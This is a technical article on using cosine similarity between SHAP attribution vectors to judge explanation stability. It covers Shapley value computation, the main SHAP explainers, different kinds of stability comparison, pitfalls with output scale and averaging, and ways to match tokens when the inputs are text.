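# Cosine similarity of SHAP attribution vectors as a measure of explanation stability

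## SHAP vectors and the comparisons that are called stability tests

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explains individual outputs of machine learning models. It gives each input feature, such as an applicant's income or a word in a sentence, a signed number called a SHAP value. This value is the feature's share of the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for a baseline, which stands in for an input about which nothing is known. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that lending, healthcare and public services now rely on such explanations to justify decisions to the people affected.

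The SHAP values for one output, listed in a fixed order, form an attribution vector with one coordinate per feature. Researchers often compare two of these vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Many people take a high cosine as a sign that explanations are stable. At least five different experiments are called stability tests, however, and a low cosine indicates a problem in only some of them. Readers need to know where the SHAP values come from to tell these cases apart.

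### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from a 1953 result in game theory by Lloyd Shapley. Several players cooperate and earn a payoff, and the problem is to split it fairly. A coalition is any subset of the players, and a value function $v$ gives the payoff that each coalition would earn on its own. The marginal contribution of player $j$ to a coalition $S$ is what $j$ adds by joining, $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. This amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every coalition that $j$ could join:

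$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players, $M$ is their number and $|S|$ is the size of the coalition. If the players arrive one by one in a random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$. Averaging what $j$ adds on arrival over all orderings therefore gives the same value.

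Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) restate in *Shapley Values*. The shares add up to the total payoff. Two players who always contribute the same amount get the same share. A player who never adds anything gets zero. If two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

(Anyone coding the formula from the uniqueness theorem in Lundberg and Lee's paper should know that it contains a misprint. The sum there runs over coalitions that include the feature, but the weight belongs to coalitions that leave it out, and for the full set of features it contains the factorial of −1. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, print the corrected weight.)

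In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so a baseline replaces the absent features. The baseline can be a single fixed input, a mask token or a whole distribution of inputs. With a distribution, $v(S)$ is the model's average output over many rows drawn from it, where the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the others take the values in the drawn row. In practice the rows come from a finite background sample, often about a hundred rows of training data. Changing the baseline changes $v$ and so, in general, the SHAP values.

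The first of the four properties now becomes the sum rule, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M = f(x) - v(\varnothing)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input and $v(\varnothing)$, the value of the empty coalition, is the baseline output.

A small example shows all of this at work. Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = 10 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, whose last term is an interaction: the effect of each feature depends on the other. Let the input be (1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0). There are four coalitions. With neither feature present the output is 10, with only the first it is 13, with only the second it is 12, and with both it is 19. Each feature has two coalitions to join, the empty one and the one that holds the other feature, and both have weight ½:

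$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(13-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(19-12) = 5$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(12-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(19-13) = 4$$

The attribution vector is (5, 4), and its coordinates sum to 9, which is 19 − 10. The interaction term is 4 for this input, and each feature gets half of it on top of what it contributes alone. The sum rule does not determine how the 9 is divided. The vectors (4, 5) and (20, −11) also sum to 9 and are both wrong, so an explainer can pass a check on the total and still divide it incorrectly.

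### How the explainers get their values

Two features make four coalitions, and each added feature doubles the number because it can be in or out of every existing coalition. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, twenty give over a million and thirty over a billion. With a background sample of 100 rows, each coalition requires about 100 model evaluations. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 test cases from a credit-scoring dataset with ten features, using 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. This required roughly 920 million model evaluations and took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

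So in most applications the explainer has to estimate the SHAP values or use special structure in the model. Its evaluation budget is the number of coalitions it runs the model on to produce one attribution vector.

Kernel SHAP uses regression to predict the model's output from which features are present. With the right weights on the coalitions, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. The weights are largest for coalitions with a single feature present or a single feature missing, so Kernel SHAP includes those first and uses the rest of its budget to sample other coalitions at random. In an example from Kelodjou and colleagues with 15 features and a budget of 1,200, the explainer enumerates the 30 coalitions with one feature present or absent and the 210 with two, then draws the remaining 960 at random. With a budget of exactly 30 or 240, every run would use the same coalitions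 because none would be drawn at random. The default budget in the SHAP library is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. Since version 0.47, the library also selects only ten features by default, so a longer vector from Kernel SHAP may consist mostly of zeros.

Permutation SHAP draws a random ordering of the features, adds them one at a time in that order and then in reverse, and averages the changes in output. In the example above, adding the first feature and then the second gives contributions of 3 and 6. The reverse order gives 7 and 2, so the averages are 5 and 4, which are exact. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one ordering and its reverse always give exact values if the model has no interactions among three or more features. For other models, the result depends on which orderings are drawn, and the SHAP documentation lists a seed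 argument for reproducing them.

TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, and computes the values exactly from their structure, without sampling coalitions. It has two main versions. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) defines $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, the average output among inputs that share the known feature values. The SHAP library approximates this from counts of how many training rows went down each branch. If the user supplies a background dataset, the library by default uses the second version, which replaces absent features without regard to how they vary with the present ones. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the algorithm for this version.

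For text, the features are tokens, which are the words, parts of words or punctuation marks that a language model takes as input. A masker hides tokens by replacing them with a mask token, or with an ellipsis if the model's tokenizer has no mask token. According to the SHAP documentation, it returns a single masked text, so there is no background sample to average over. The explainer usually used with it, Partition SHAP, arranges the tokens in a hierarchy of groups and divides the credit from the top down. This produces Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but designed for grouped players. The SHAP documentation gives the running time as quadratic in the number of tokens if the hierarchy is balanced. The procedure uses no random draws. If it reaches its limit on model evaluations early, credit stays with a group of neighbouring tokens, according to SHAP's *Partition explainer*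 page.

Random sampling of coalitions or orderings therefore affects only Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP. The background sample is a second source of randomness, and it affects TreeSHAP too. If a researcher draws a new one for each run, the values will change even when the computation is exact.

### Five comparisons under one name

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | What a low score can mean |
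|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Model, input, baseline, settings | The explainer's random draws | The estimates are too noisy |
| Perturbed input | Model, explainer, baseline, usually the predicted class | The input, slightly | Noisy estimates, or a model that behaves differently at the two points |
| Retrained model | Input, training data and procedure, explainer, baseline | The random seed of the training, and so the model | Noisy estimates, or models that rely on different features |
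| Grouped inputs | Model, explainer, baseline, and the label or origin of the inputs | The whole input | Noisy estimates, or different reasons for the same output |
| Two methods | Model, input | The explanation method, or the precision of the calculation | Approximation error, or two different definitions of the values |

Papers use the terms "stability" and "robustness" inconsistently. Kelodjou and colleagues reserve "stability" for reruns and use "robustness" for perturbed inputs, but *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses "stability" for perturbed inputs. Two papers that both find SHAP unstable may therefore be describing different defects.

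When SHAP is rerun with the same model, input and baseline, the formula has exactly one answer. If two runs give different vectors, at least one is wrong, and the error comes from the explainer rather than the model. The exception is a model that is itself random, such as a neural network with dropout left on, because it isn't really fixed between runs. Two runs can also agree and both be wrong. A method without random draws automatically scores a perfect 1. Only nondeterministic methods therefore need this test, according to a catalogue of evaluation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

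Rerun variation can be large enough to matter. Kelodjou and colleagues explained one case from a dry bean dataset 20 times, with a budget of 200 coalitions, and the overlap between the sets of selected features was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hwang and colleagues compared which feature had the largest absolute SHAP value in each run. For a neural network on the ten-feature credit data, this leading feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading feature kept its place in about 96 to 97% of runs, so the problem varies greatly from case to case. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions and the budget covered them all, so the variation on the credit data most likely came from redrawing the 100 background rows. Each new background sample also changes the baseline slightly, so these runs were not exact repeats. If the researcher's intended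 baseline is the whole training distribution, treating the variation as sampling error seems reasonable.

Noise of this kind affects every other comparison in which the explainer samples. A cosine of 0.9 between the SHAP vectors of an input and its perturbed copy is little evidence of the perturbation's effect if two runs on the unchanged input also give 0.9. It therefore makes sense to rerun the explainer on the unchanged input first.

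The perturbed-input test rests on the idea that similar inputs should get similar explanations. A 2018 metric by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measures this as the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Agarwal and colleagues object that this assumes the model behaves the same way at both points. They trained a small neural network on a toy dataset and found perturbed inputs that kept their predicted class while their internal representations lay close to those of the other class. They argue that the explanation ought to change in such cases. Their own metrics divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation, or in its output.

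The difficulty arises even with a linear model. If the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee give each feature's SHAP value as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose income has a weight of 2 and an average of 50. An applicant with an income of 51 gets a SHAP value of +2 for income, and one with an income of 49 gets −2. Both values are exact. If the other features have large SHAP values, this change of sign barely affects the cosine similarity. But if an applicant is close to average on every feature, a tiny change in the inputs can reverse the direction of the whole vector.

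Retraining a model raises a similar problem. Suppose two features have the same value in nearly every row of the training data. One training run may produce a model that uses only the first feature, and another may produce a model that uses only the second. Their predictions are almost always identical, yet for the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, their SHAP vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Both explanations are correct. They differ because the data did not determine which feature the model would use, which matters to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the data rather than about one trained model.

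Hwang and colleagues tried to separate this effect from rerun variation by changing the training seed and the explainer seed one at a time. Explanations generally differed more between retrained models than between reruns on datasets of 392 and 988 rows, but the reverse was true on datasets of about 45,000 rows. This is plausible because models trained on little data can differ more. The separation is imperfect because the seed setting does not control which coalitions Kernel SHAP samples when it uses only some of them.

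The interpretation of a low score changes most when the inputs are grouped. Here a researcher takes many different inputs with something in common, such as loan applications that a model refused or texts that one language model wrote, and checks whether their attribution vectors are similar. The score can be low even when the explainer has made no error. In the model from the worked example, the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 9) both produce an output of 19, but their exact attribution vectors are (9, 0) and (0, 9), so the cosine is 0. An explainer that returned similar vectors for these inputs would be wrong, because the output is due to the first feature in one case and the second in the other. Similarly, a bank might refuse one applicant for a poor payment history and another for the size of the loan.

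Increasing the evaluation budget is a practical way to distinguish sampling noise from real differences between explanations. With the background rows fixed, a larger budget pushes the rerun score towards 1, because both runs approach the same attribution vector. No budget will make (9, 0) and (0, 9) similar. If the score for a group stays low while reruns on each input agree almost perfectly, the low score comes from a real difference between the explanations, not sampling noise. This doesn't establish whether the explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes.

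A comparison of two SHAP methods isolates estimation error only if both use the same value function. Mayer and Wüthrich met this condition when they computed exact Shapley values for a four-player game and compared them with 1,000 repeated Kernel SHAP estimates at each of several sample sizes. They also warn that TreeSHAP usually gives different results from Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP, mainly because it uses a conditional value function and the other two typically do not. This warning applies to TreeSHAP run without a background dataset. Supplying one can make the definitions agree.

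The choice of definition alone can lower the cosine similarity between two SHAP vectors. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and in the data $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$ and both average zero. For the input (1, 1), replacing the absent feature independently of the other gives the vector (1, 0), because the model ignores $x_2$. The conditional definition gives (½, ½), because knowing either feature determines the output. Both vectors are calculated correctly, but the cosine between them is about 0.71.

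The two vectors can also explain different model outputs. By default, TreeSHAP explains an XGBoost classifier, a common type of tree ensemble, in log-odds, while a user may well give Kernel SHAP a function that returns probabilities. Both vectors then satisfy the sum rule, but their values add up to different totals.

Hwang and colleagues found a case in which SHAP values agree closely across reruns but not with a reference. It arises from a popular shortcut that replaces the background sample with cluster centres summarising the training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features under this shortcut differed from those under the full training background by more than a randomised reference level in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for background rows drawn at random. The shortcut's values aren't simply wrong, because the cluster centres amount to a different baseline,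 but the user may not have meant to choose that baseline.

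## Computing the cosine and what it registers

For two attribution vectors $a$ and $b$ that list the same $M$ features in the same order, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} b_j^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies each feature's two SHAP values and adds up the products. A feature raises the score if its two values have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. Dividing by the lengths $\|a\|$ and $\|b\|$ makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions. In the two-feature worked example above, the correct attribution vector was (5, 4). Its cosine with the wrong vector (4, 5) is 40/41, or about 0.98, and its cosine with the wrong vector (20, −11) is about 0.38.

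Any numerical library does this in one line. Most of the mistakes happen before that line, in deciding what goes into the vectors.

### Fixing the output

SHAP explains one number at a time, so a model with several outputs has several attribution vectors for the same input. A researcher has to pick one output and use it throughout. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* when they compared SHAP with other attribution methods on features inside a small language model. For each of their two classifiers, they used every method to explain the same number, and they did not treat the two classifiers' scales as comparable.

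The choice of class matters most in binary tasks. The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so a coalition with the value $v(S)$ for one class has the value $1 - v(S)$ for the other. Switching classes therefore changes the sign of every marginal contribution, and so of every SHAP value. The same happens with log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, because the log-odds of one class are minus those of the other. An input's explanations for the two classes therefore have a cosine of exactly −1, although they contain the same information.

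Code that explains whichever class the model predicts can accidentally flip the sign of the cosine. Suppose a small perturbation lowers an applicant's probability of refusal from 0.51 to 0.49. The SHAP values for refusal may hardly change, but the code now explains approval, and a cosine that should be near 1 comes out near −1. Explaining the same class for every input is safer.

A less obvious choice is whether to explain the model's log-odds or its probabilities. The two always rise and fall together, but their attribution vectors often point in different directions. For example, suppose a model's log-odds are $1 + x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. With that distribution as the baseline, the attribution vector for the input (−0.3, 0.3) is (−0.3, 0.3) on the log-odds scale and about (0.02, 0.07) on the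 probability scale. The first feature's attribution changes sign, and the cosine between the two vectors is a little under 0.5.

The sign changes because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens as the probability approaches 1. Around log-odds of 1, spreading the values lowers the average probability, because lower values reduce it more than higher values raise it. Fixing the first feature at −0.3 lowers the log-odds slightly but also removes that feature's spread, which here raises the average probability by more than the lower log-odds reduce it.

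Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived formulas for models of this kind and simulated a million inputs. With the same mean and spreads as in the example, the log-odds and probability explanations had different signs for a feature in 10.7% of cases and different leading features in 5.5%. With spreads a hundred times smaller, the figures fell to 0.23% and 0.11%, because the curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. They also computed SHAP values for the accept-or-reject decision itself. These values jump at the decision threshold, so a perturbed-input test near the threshold can give a low cosine even though the underlying probability has barely changed. They advise explaining the output that the application uses.

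The TreeSHAP summary plots in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) show the same problem, ordering the important features differently for log-odds and for probabilities. A researcher also cannot compute averages on one scale and convert them later. If the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, two values taken from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The average of the two probabilities is 0.74.

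Changing the output's unit does not affect the cosine if it only multiplies every value by the same positive number. The cosines are the same whether log-odds use base 2 or natural logarithms, and whether prices are in euros or dollars.

### Coordinates, short vectors and averages

The next step is to align the coordinates. In a table of loan applications, a column such as income means the same thing in every row, so the researcher only has to check that both vectors use the same column order. Two sentences have no shared columns, so for text the researcher has to choose a rule for matching coordinates.

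The cosine is undefined for a vector of zero length because the formula divides by zero. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, drop every vector shorter than $10^{-9}$, which removed none of their 9,191. A threshold this low catches only vectors that are zero up to rounding error, and it keeps vectors so short that sampling noise determines their direction. For example, if two runs give (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02), their cosine is 0.8. The same differences of 0.01 between (1.02, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.02) give a cosine above 0.9999. A threshold based on how much the vectors vary between reruns would be more useful. The researcher should also report how many vectors the filter removed, because the score describes only the inputs that are left.

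An attribution vector can be long even when the model's output is close to the baseline. The vector (5, −5) sums to zero, so the output equals the baseline output, but both features have large effects that cancel.

Two vectors have a single cosine. For a group of $k$ vectors, researchers usually compute the cosine for each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs and average them to get the mean pairwise cosine. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for texts with the same sentiment label and calls the result the Explanation Stability Score. The average must exclude each vector's cosine with itself. Five vectors at right angles to one another should score 0, but averaging the whole 5 × 5 table of cosines, including the 1s on the diagonal, gives 0.2.

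### Reasons to use it

The cosine uses the signs of SHAP values. If income counts for an applicant in one explanation and against them in the other, the cosine goes down, whereas a comparison of absolute values would not show the change. Computing the cosine also takes little computation compared with the model evaluations needed for the SHAP values.

SHAP values can be compared across features because they all share the unit of the model's output. A cosine between raw inputs makes little sense if one column is an income in dollars and another is a number of missed payments, because the income will dominate the result. Banerjee and Raichura give this as their reason for comparing SHAP vectors instead of raw features. Their 12 features include step counts, message lengths and fractions, and SHAP expresses each as an effect on the predicted log-odds of success.

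Ignoring overall scale can also be an advantage. Two retrained models may rely on the same features in the same proportions while one gives more extreme outputs, and someone interested in the proportions would want to treat their explanations as equal.

Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, argue for using the cosine rather than distance. Their explanations come from integrated gradients, another attribution method, but the comparison works the same way. In their example, the attributions for three perturbed copies of an image are equally far from the original's, measured by the sum of absolute differences. The three agree with the original to very different degrees on the order of the features, and the cosine follows that agreement while the distance stays the same. They also prove that a higher cosine goes with a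 higher expected rank agreement. The proof requires non-negative values and a particular kind of path from one vector to the other, so it doesn't cover SHAP vectors with mixed signs.

### Distance and correlation

The cosine and the ordinary Euclidean distance are closely related. Expanding the squared distance between any two vectors and rearranging gives

$$\|a-b\|^2 = (\|a\|-\|b\|)^2 + 2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\,(1-\cos(a,b))$$

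The first term depends only on the lengths, and the cosine appears only in the second. If both vectors have length 1, the first term is zero and the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves this special case and notes that cosine and distance then rank neighbours identically. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether to keep the lengths.

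The formula also shows that differences between scores near 1 are larger than they look. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees and a distance of 0.14 between vectors of length 1. At 0.95, the angle is 18 degrees and the distance is 0.32.

Pearson correlation is the cosine of two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean from its coordinates. This subtraction is hard to justify for SHAP values. By the sum rule, they add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, so their mean is that difference divided by the number of features. Pearson correlation therefore subtracts an equal share of the difference from every feature, including features that had no effect, and zero no longer means "no contribution".

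As a result, adding columns that the model never uses changes the Pearson correlation but not the cosine. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8 and a Pearson correlation of −1. Adding eight unused features, each with a SHAP value of zero, leaves the cosine at 0.8 but raises the correlation to 0.76. Wang and Kong also object that when the values in a vector are all nearly equal, small changes can move the correlation anywhere between −1 and 1.

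### What a high cosine can hide

The four comparisons below all have a cosine of at least 0.97, although each involves a change that a reader of the explanation might care about.

| First vector | Second vector | Cosine | Pearson | Distance | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, −0.20) | (0.05, 0.03, −0.02) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | Every value is ten times smaller |
| (0.30, 0.29, 0.05) | (0.29, 0.30, 0.05) | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.01 | The leading feature |
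| (0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11) | 0.995 | −1 | 0.02 | All of the top three features |
| (1.00, 0.10, 0.05, −0.05) | (1.00, −0.10, −0.05, 0.05) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.24 | Three of the four signs |

In the first row, the model's output is 0.60 above the baseline in one case and 0.06 above it in the other. If the outputs are probabilities, the first case could be a confident refusal and the second close to average. Reporting the lengths of the vectors with the cosine would reveal this difference.

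The second and third rows are more debatable. No SHAP value moved by more than 0.01, so a cosine near 1 is arguably right. The leading feature in the second row was almost tied with the next one, so ordinary sampling noise could have swapped them; *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures the stability of rankings by how clearly pairs of features can be separated. But if a bank sent each refused applicant the top three reasons, the two letters for the third row would have no reason in common, and a reported cosine of 0.995 would not show this. If people will see only a short list, the researcher has to test the list as well.

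I find the fourth row the most worrying.

The first feature contributes 0.985 to the score because the formula multiplies the two vectors' SHAP values feature by feature, and the first feature's value is at least ten times larger than any other. The other three features have reversed signs and together subtract 0.015; they would add 0.015 if their signs matched. Reversing only the first feature's sign gives a cosine of −0.97. When one feature dominates every explanation, the cosine mostly measures whether that feature kept its sign.

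### What the average over a group can hide

Averaging over pairs loses more information. Divide each of the $k$ attribution vectors by its length, so that all have length 1, and let $u$ be the mean of the results. The squared length of their sum is $k^2\|u\|^2$. Multiplying the sum out gives $k$ products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and $k(k-1)$ products of two different vectors, whose average is the mean pairwise cosine $C$. So

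$$k^2\|u\|^2 = k + k(k-1)\,C \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad C = \frac{k\|u\|^2 - 1}{k-1}$$

This saves a lot of computation. One of the agents that Banerjee and Raichura studied has 2,938 vectors, which form about 4.3 million pairs, but a researcher needs to compute only the mean of the 2,938 unit vectors.

The identity also means that the score depends only on $k$ and the length of the mean vector $u$, so groups of the same size can get the same score even when their vectors are arranged very differently. If half of 100 vectors point in one direction and half in exactly the opposite direction, the mean is zero and the score is −1/99, or about −0.01. A hundred vectors scattered at random in all directions also score about 0. The score is therefore nearly the same for a model with two perfectly regular patterns of explanation as for a model with none.

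Other scores are just as ambiguous. A large set of explanations split 90 to 10 between opposite directions scores about 0.64. Identical explanations would get the same score if the code had explained the wrong class for one input in ten. Two equal groups at right angles score about 0.5. A histogram of the individual cosines usually reveals such groups. Opposite groups, for example, produce values only near 1 and −1.

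The lowest possible score for k vectors is −1/(k − 1), which occurs when the mean vector is zero. Sakib and colleagues describe a cosine of −1 as complete dissimilarity, but the average for 100 vectors cannot fall below about −0.01. For a single pair, −1 means that the same features matter in the same proportions with all their signs reversed, so the two vectors are still closely related.

Banerjee and Raichura trained a classifier to predict whether an agent would solve a software engineering task, using 12 features of the agent's run, such as its number of steps and error rate. They then computed the mean pairwise cosine of the SHAP vectors for each agent's runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83, while three agents built on open Llama models scored between 0.065 and 0.086. Banerjee and Raichura interpret the low scores as behaviour scattered across different strategies.

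That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the scores. A 63 to 37 split between two opposite and perfectly consistent groups would also produce the largest Llama agent's 0.071. When Banerjee and Raichura clustered the SHAP vectors of all the agents together, two clusters fitted better than three. There is also reason to expect opposed groups. By the sum rule, a run's SHAP values sum to a positive number if its predicted log-odds of success are above the baseline and a negative number if they are below. An agent with many runs on both sides will therefore tend to have vectors that point in opposing directions, even if it works in much the same way throughout. Histograms for each agent, or separate scores for runs above and below the baseline, would help settle the question. Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that they did not test whether their results depend on the similarity measure.

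### The objection from learned embeddings

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) is the best-known criticism of cosine similarity in machine learning. It concerns embeddings, which are vectors that a model learns as representations of things such as films or words. In the recommender systems the paper analyses, each user and each item has an embedding, and the model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two, $a \cdot b$.

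Two films with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the second coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the second coordinate of every user by 3, every prediction stays the same, because the two changes cancel in the product. But the films become (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their cosine becomes −0.8. If we instead divide the films' coordinate by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the cosine becomes 0.8. The predictions give no reason to prefer any of these versions over the others.

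Training determines whether this freedom exists. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties on large values. A penalty on the product of the user and item matrices permits any such rescaling, including an extreme case that makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. A penalty on each matrix separately allows only rotations, which do not change cosines. Steck and colleagues attribute the problem to the freedom in the embeddings rather than to cosine. Bouhsine agrees with the mathematics and argues that the remedy is to constrain embeddings to length 1 during training.

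*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the argument to hidden layers of neural networks. Cain transformed the hidden coordinates of two trained networks and adjusted the next layer in each to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average for a network that recognises handwritten digits and by 0.05 for one that classifies photographs.

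This arbitrariness does not extend to cosines between SHAP vectors for a model's inputs. SHAP runs the model on different coalitions and uses only the outputs, so Cain's internal changes leave every SHAP value unchanged. Nor can anyone triple one coordinate of an attribution vector and compensate elsewhere, because each coordinate is a particular feature's share of the output. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that only one explanation has the required properties once the model, the input and the rule for replacing absent features are fixed.

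Changing a feature's units does not reintroduce the problem, because SHAP values computed with a fixed baseline input stay the same when the model, input and baseline are all converted to the new units. For example, a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property affine scale invariance.

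The criticism does carry over in one respect, because the cosine depends on the coordinates, which in SHAP are features that somebody chose. Suppose a model adds up two debts, with a baseline of zero. One applicant has debts of (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Their attribution vectors are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. A researcher could instead describe the same applicants by their total debt and the difference between the two debts. The model's output is the total, so both applicants would get the attribution vector (1, 0), and the cosine would be 1. Both descriptions are correct, so the researcher would need a reason from outside the calculation to prefer one.

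Splitting a feature has a similar effect. Suppose two explanations are (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3), with a cosine of 0.6. Now replace the first feature with four identical copies, each with a quarter of the original weight in the model. If SHAP replaces absent features independently, each copy gets 0.15. The four still add up to 0.6, but their contribution to the dot product falls from 0.36 to 0.09. The second feature contributes −0.09, so the cosine drops to 0. Real datasets often contain near-copies, such as several measures of the same payment history. Adding up the SHAP values of related columns before computing the cosine would restore the 0.6, but the researcher has to decide which columns belong together before seeing the scores.

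## Matching coordinates when the inputs are text

Unlike two rows of a table, two sentences can differ in length, vocabulary and word order, so the third token of one need not correspond to the third token of the other. The researcher's rule for pairing tokens can therefore change the cosine similarity even if the model treats both texts the same way.

If a researcher runs SHAP twice on the same text, either with the same model or with a retrained one that uses the same tokenizer, the tokens are identical and the researcher can compare each token's two attributions directly. Matching becomes difficult when the text changes or the two models have different tokenizers.

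### How token positions distort the score

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the phrase "gripping story". Each word is one token, and their SHAP values for the positive class are 0.6 and 0.3. Now replace "gripping" with "enthralling". The model treats the new word just like the old one, but the tokenizer splits it into three tokens, and each gets 0.2. The attribution vectors are (0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). Padding the shorter one with zeros gives

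$$\cos = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.45}\,\sqrt{0.21}} \approx 0.59$$

The 0.3 for "story" in one text is now paired with the value for a piece of "enthralling" in the other. Adding the values of the three pieces turns the second vector into (0.6, 0.3), and the cosine becomes 1.

Inserting a word also lowers the cosine, because it shifts the words after it to new coordinates. Suppose "gripping story" becomes "a gripping story", where "a" has a SHAP value of zero and the other two words keep their values. The vectors are (0.6, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.3), with a cosine of 0.18/0.45, or 0.40. Summing tokens doesn't help here, because no word was split.

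Cutting the longer vector to the length of the shorter one is no better. For "enthralling story", it gives a high cosine of 0.95 but discards 0.5 of the SHAP values' total of 0.9. For the inserted word, it gives a cosine of 0.45.

Splits like these are routine, because most language models keep common words whole and build rarer ones from pieces. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, list how several tokenizers split the word "anticlinal". The language model BERT produces "anti", "clin" and "al". RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, produces "antic", "l" and "inal", as does GPT-4, while Llama-2 produces four pieces. BERT and RoBERTa both produce three tokens, so checking that the attribution vectors have equal length would not reveal that the tokens cover different letters.

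### Rules for pairing words

The table applies five rules to the two examples.

| Rule | "enthralling story" | "a gripping story" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position, padded with zeros | 0.59 | 0.40 | Splits and insertions both shift the values |
| Word position, tokens summed | 1.00 | 0.40 | Insertions still shift the values |
| Shared vocabulary of words | 0.20 | 1.00 | Synonyms do not match, and word order is lost |
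| Record of the edits, tokens summed | 1.00 | 1.00 | Works only if one text was made from the other |
| Whole sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | A text of one sentence always scores 1 or −1 |

Summing token values into word values takes little computation because it needs only the token values and their positions in the text. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, give each word the sum of the SHAP values of all tokens whose character spans overlap with it. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, groups tokens into words using the tokenizer's boundary markers and also sums their values. The sum rule still holds for the word values unless a token overlaps two words and is counted twice, which can happen under the overlap rule, so their total is worth checking.

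Averaging the pieces instead of summing them breaks the sum rule. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) averaged them to highlight important words for human readers, such as "ailments", which their tokenizer split into three. That may be reasonable for highlighting, but in a cosine comparison "enthralling" would get 0.2 instead of 0.6, and its phrase would score 0.87 against the original instead of 1.

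A shared vocabulary gives every word in the collection its own coordinate. A text's vector holds the SHAP value of each word it contains and zeros for the others. Inserting a word no longer shifts the words after it to different coordinates, but synonyms such as "gripping" and "enthralling" are now treated as unrelated. Two texts with no words in common have a cosine similarity of 0, however similar their meaning. The researcher also has to decide how to combine the values of repeated words. If "good" has a value of +0.4 in one place and −0.4 after "not" in another, adding them gives 0, and the word seems to have had no effect.

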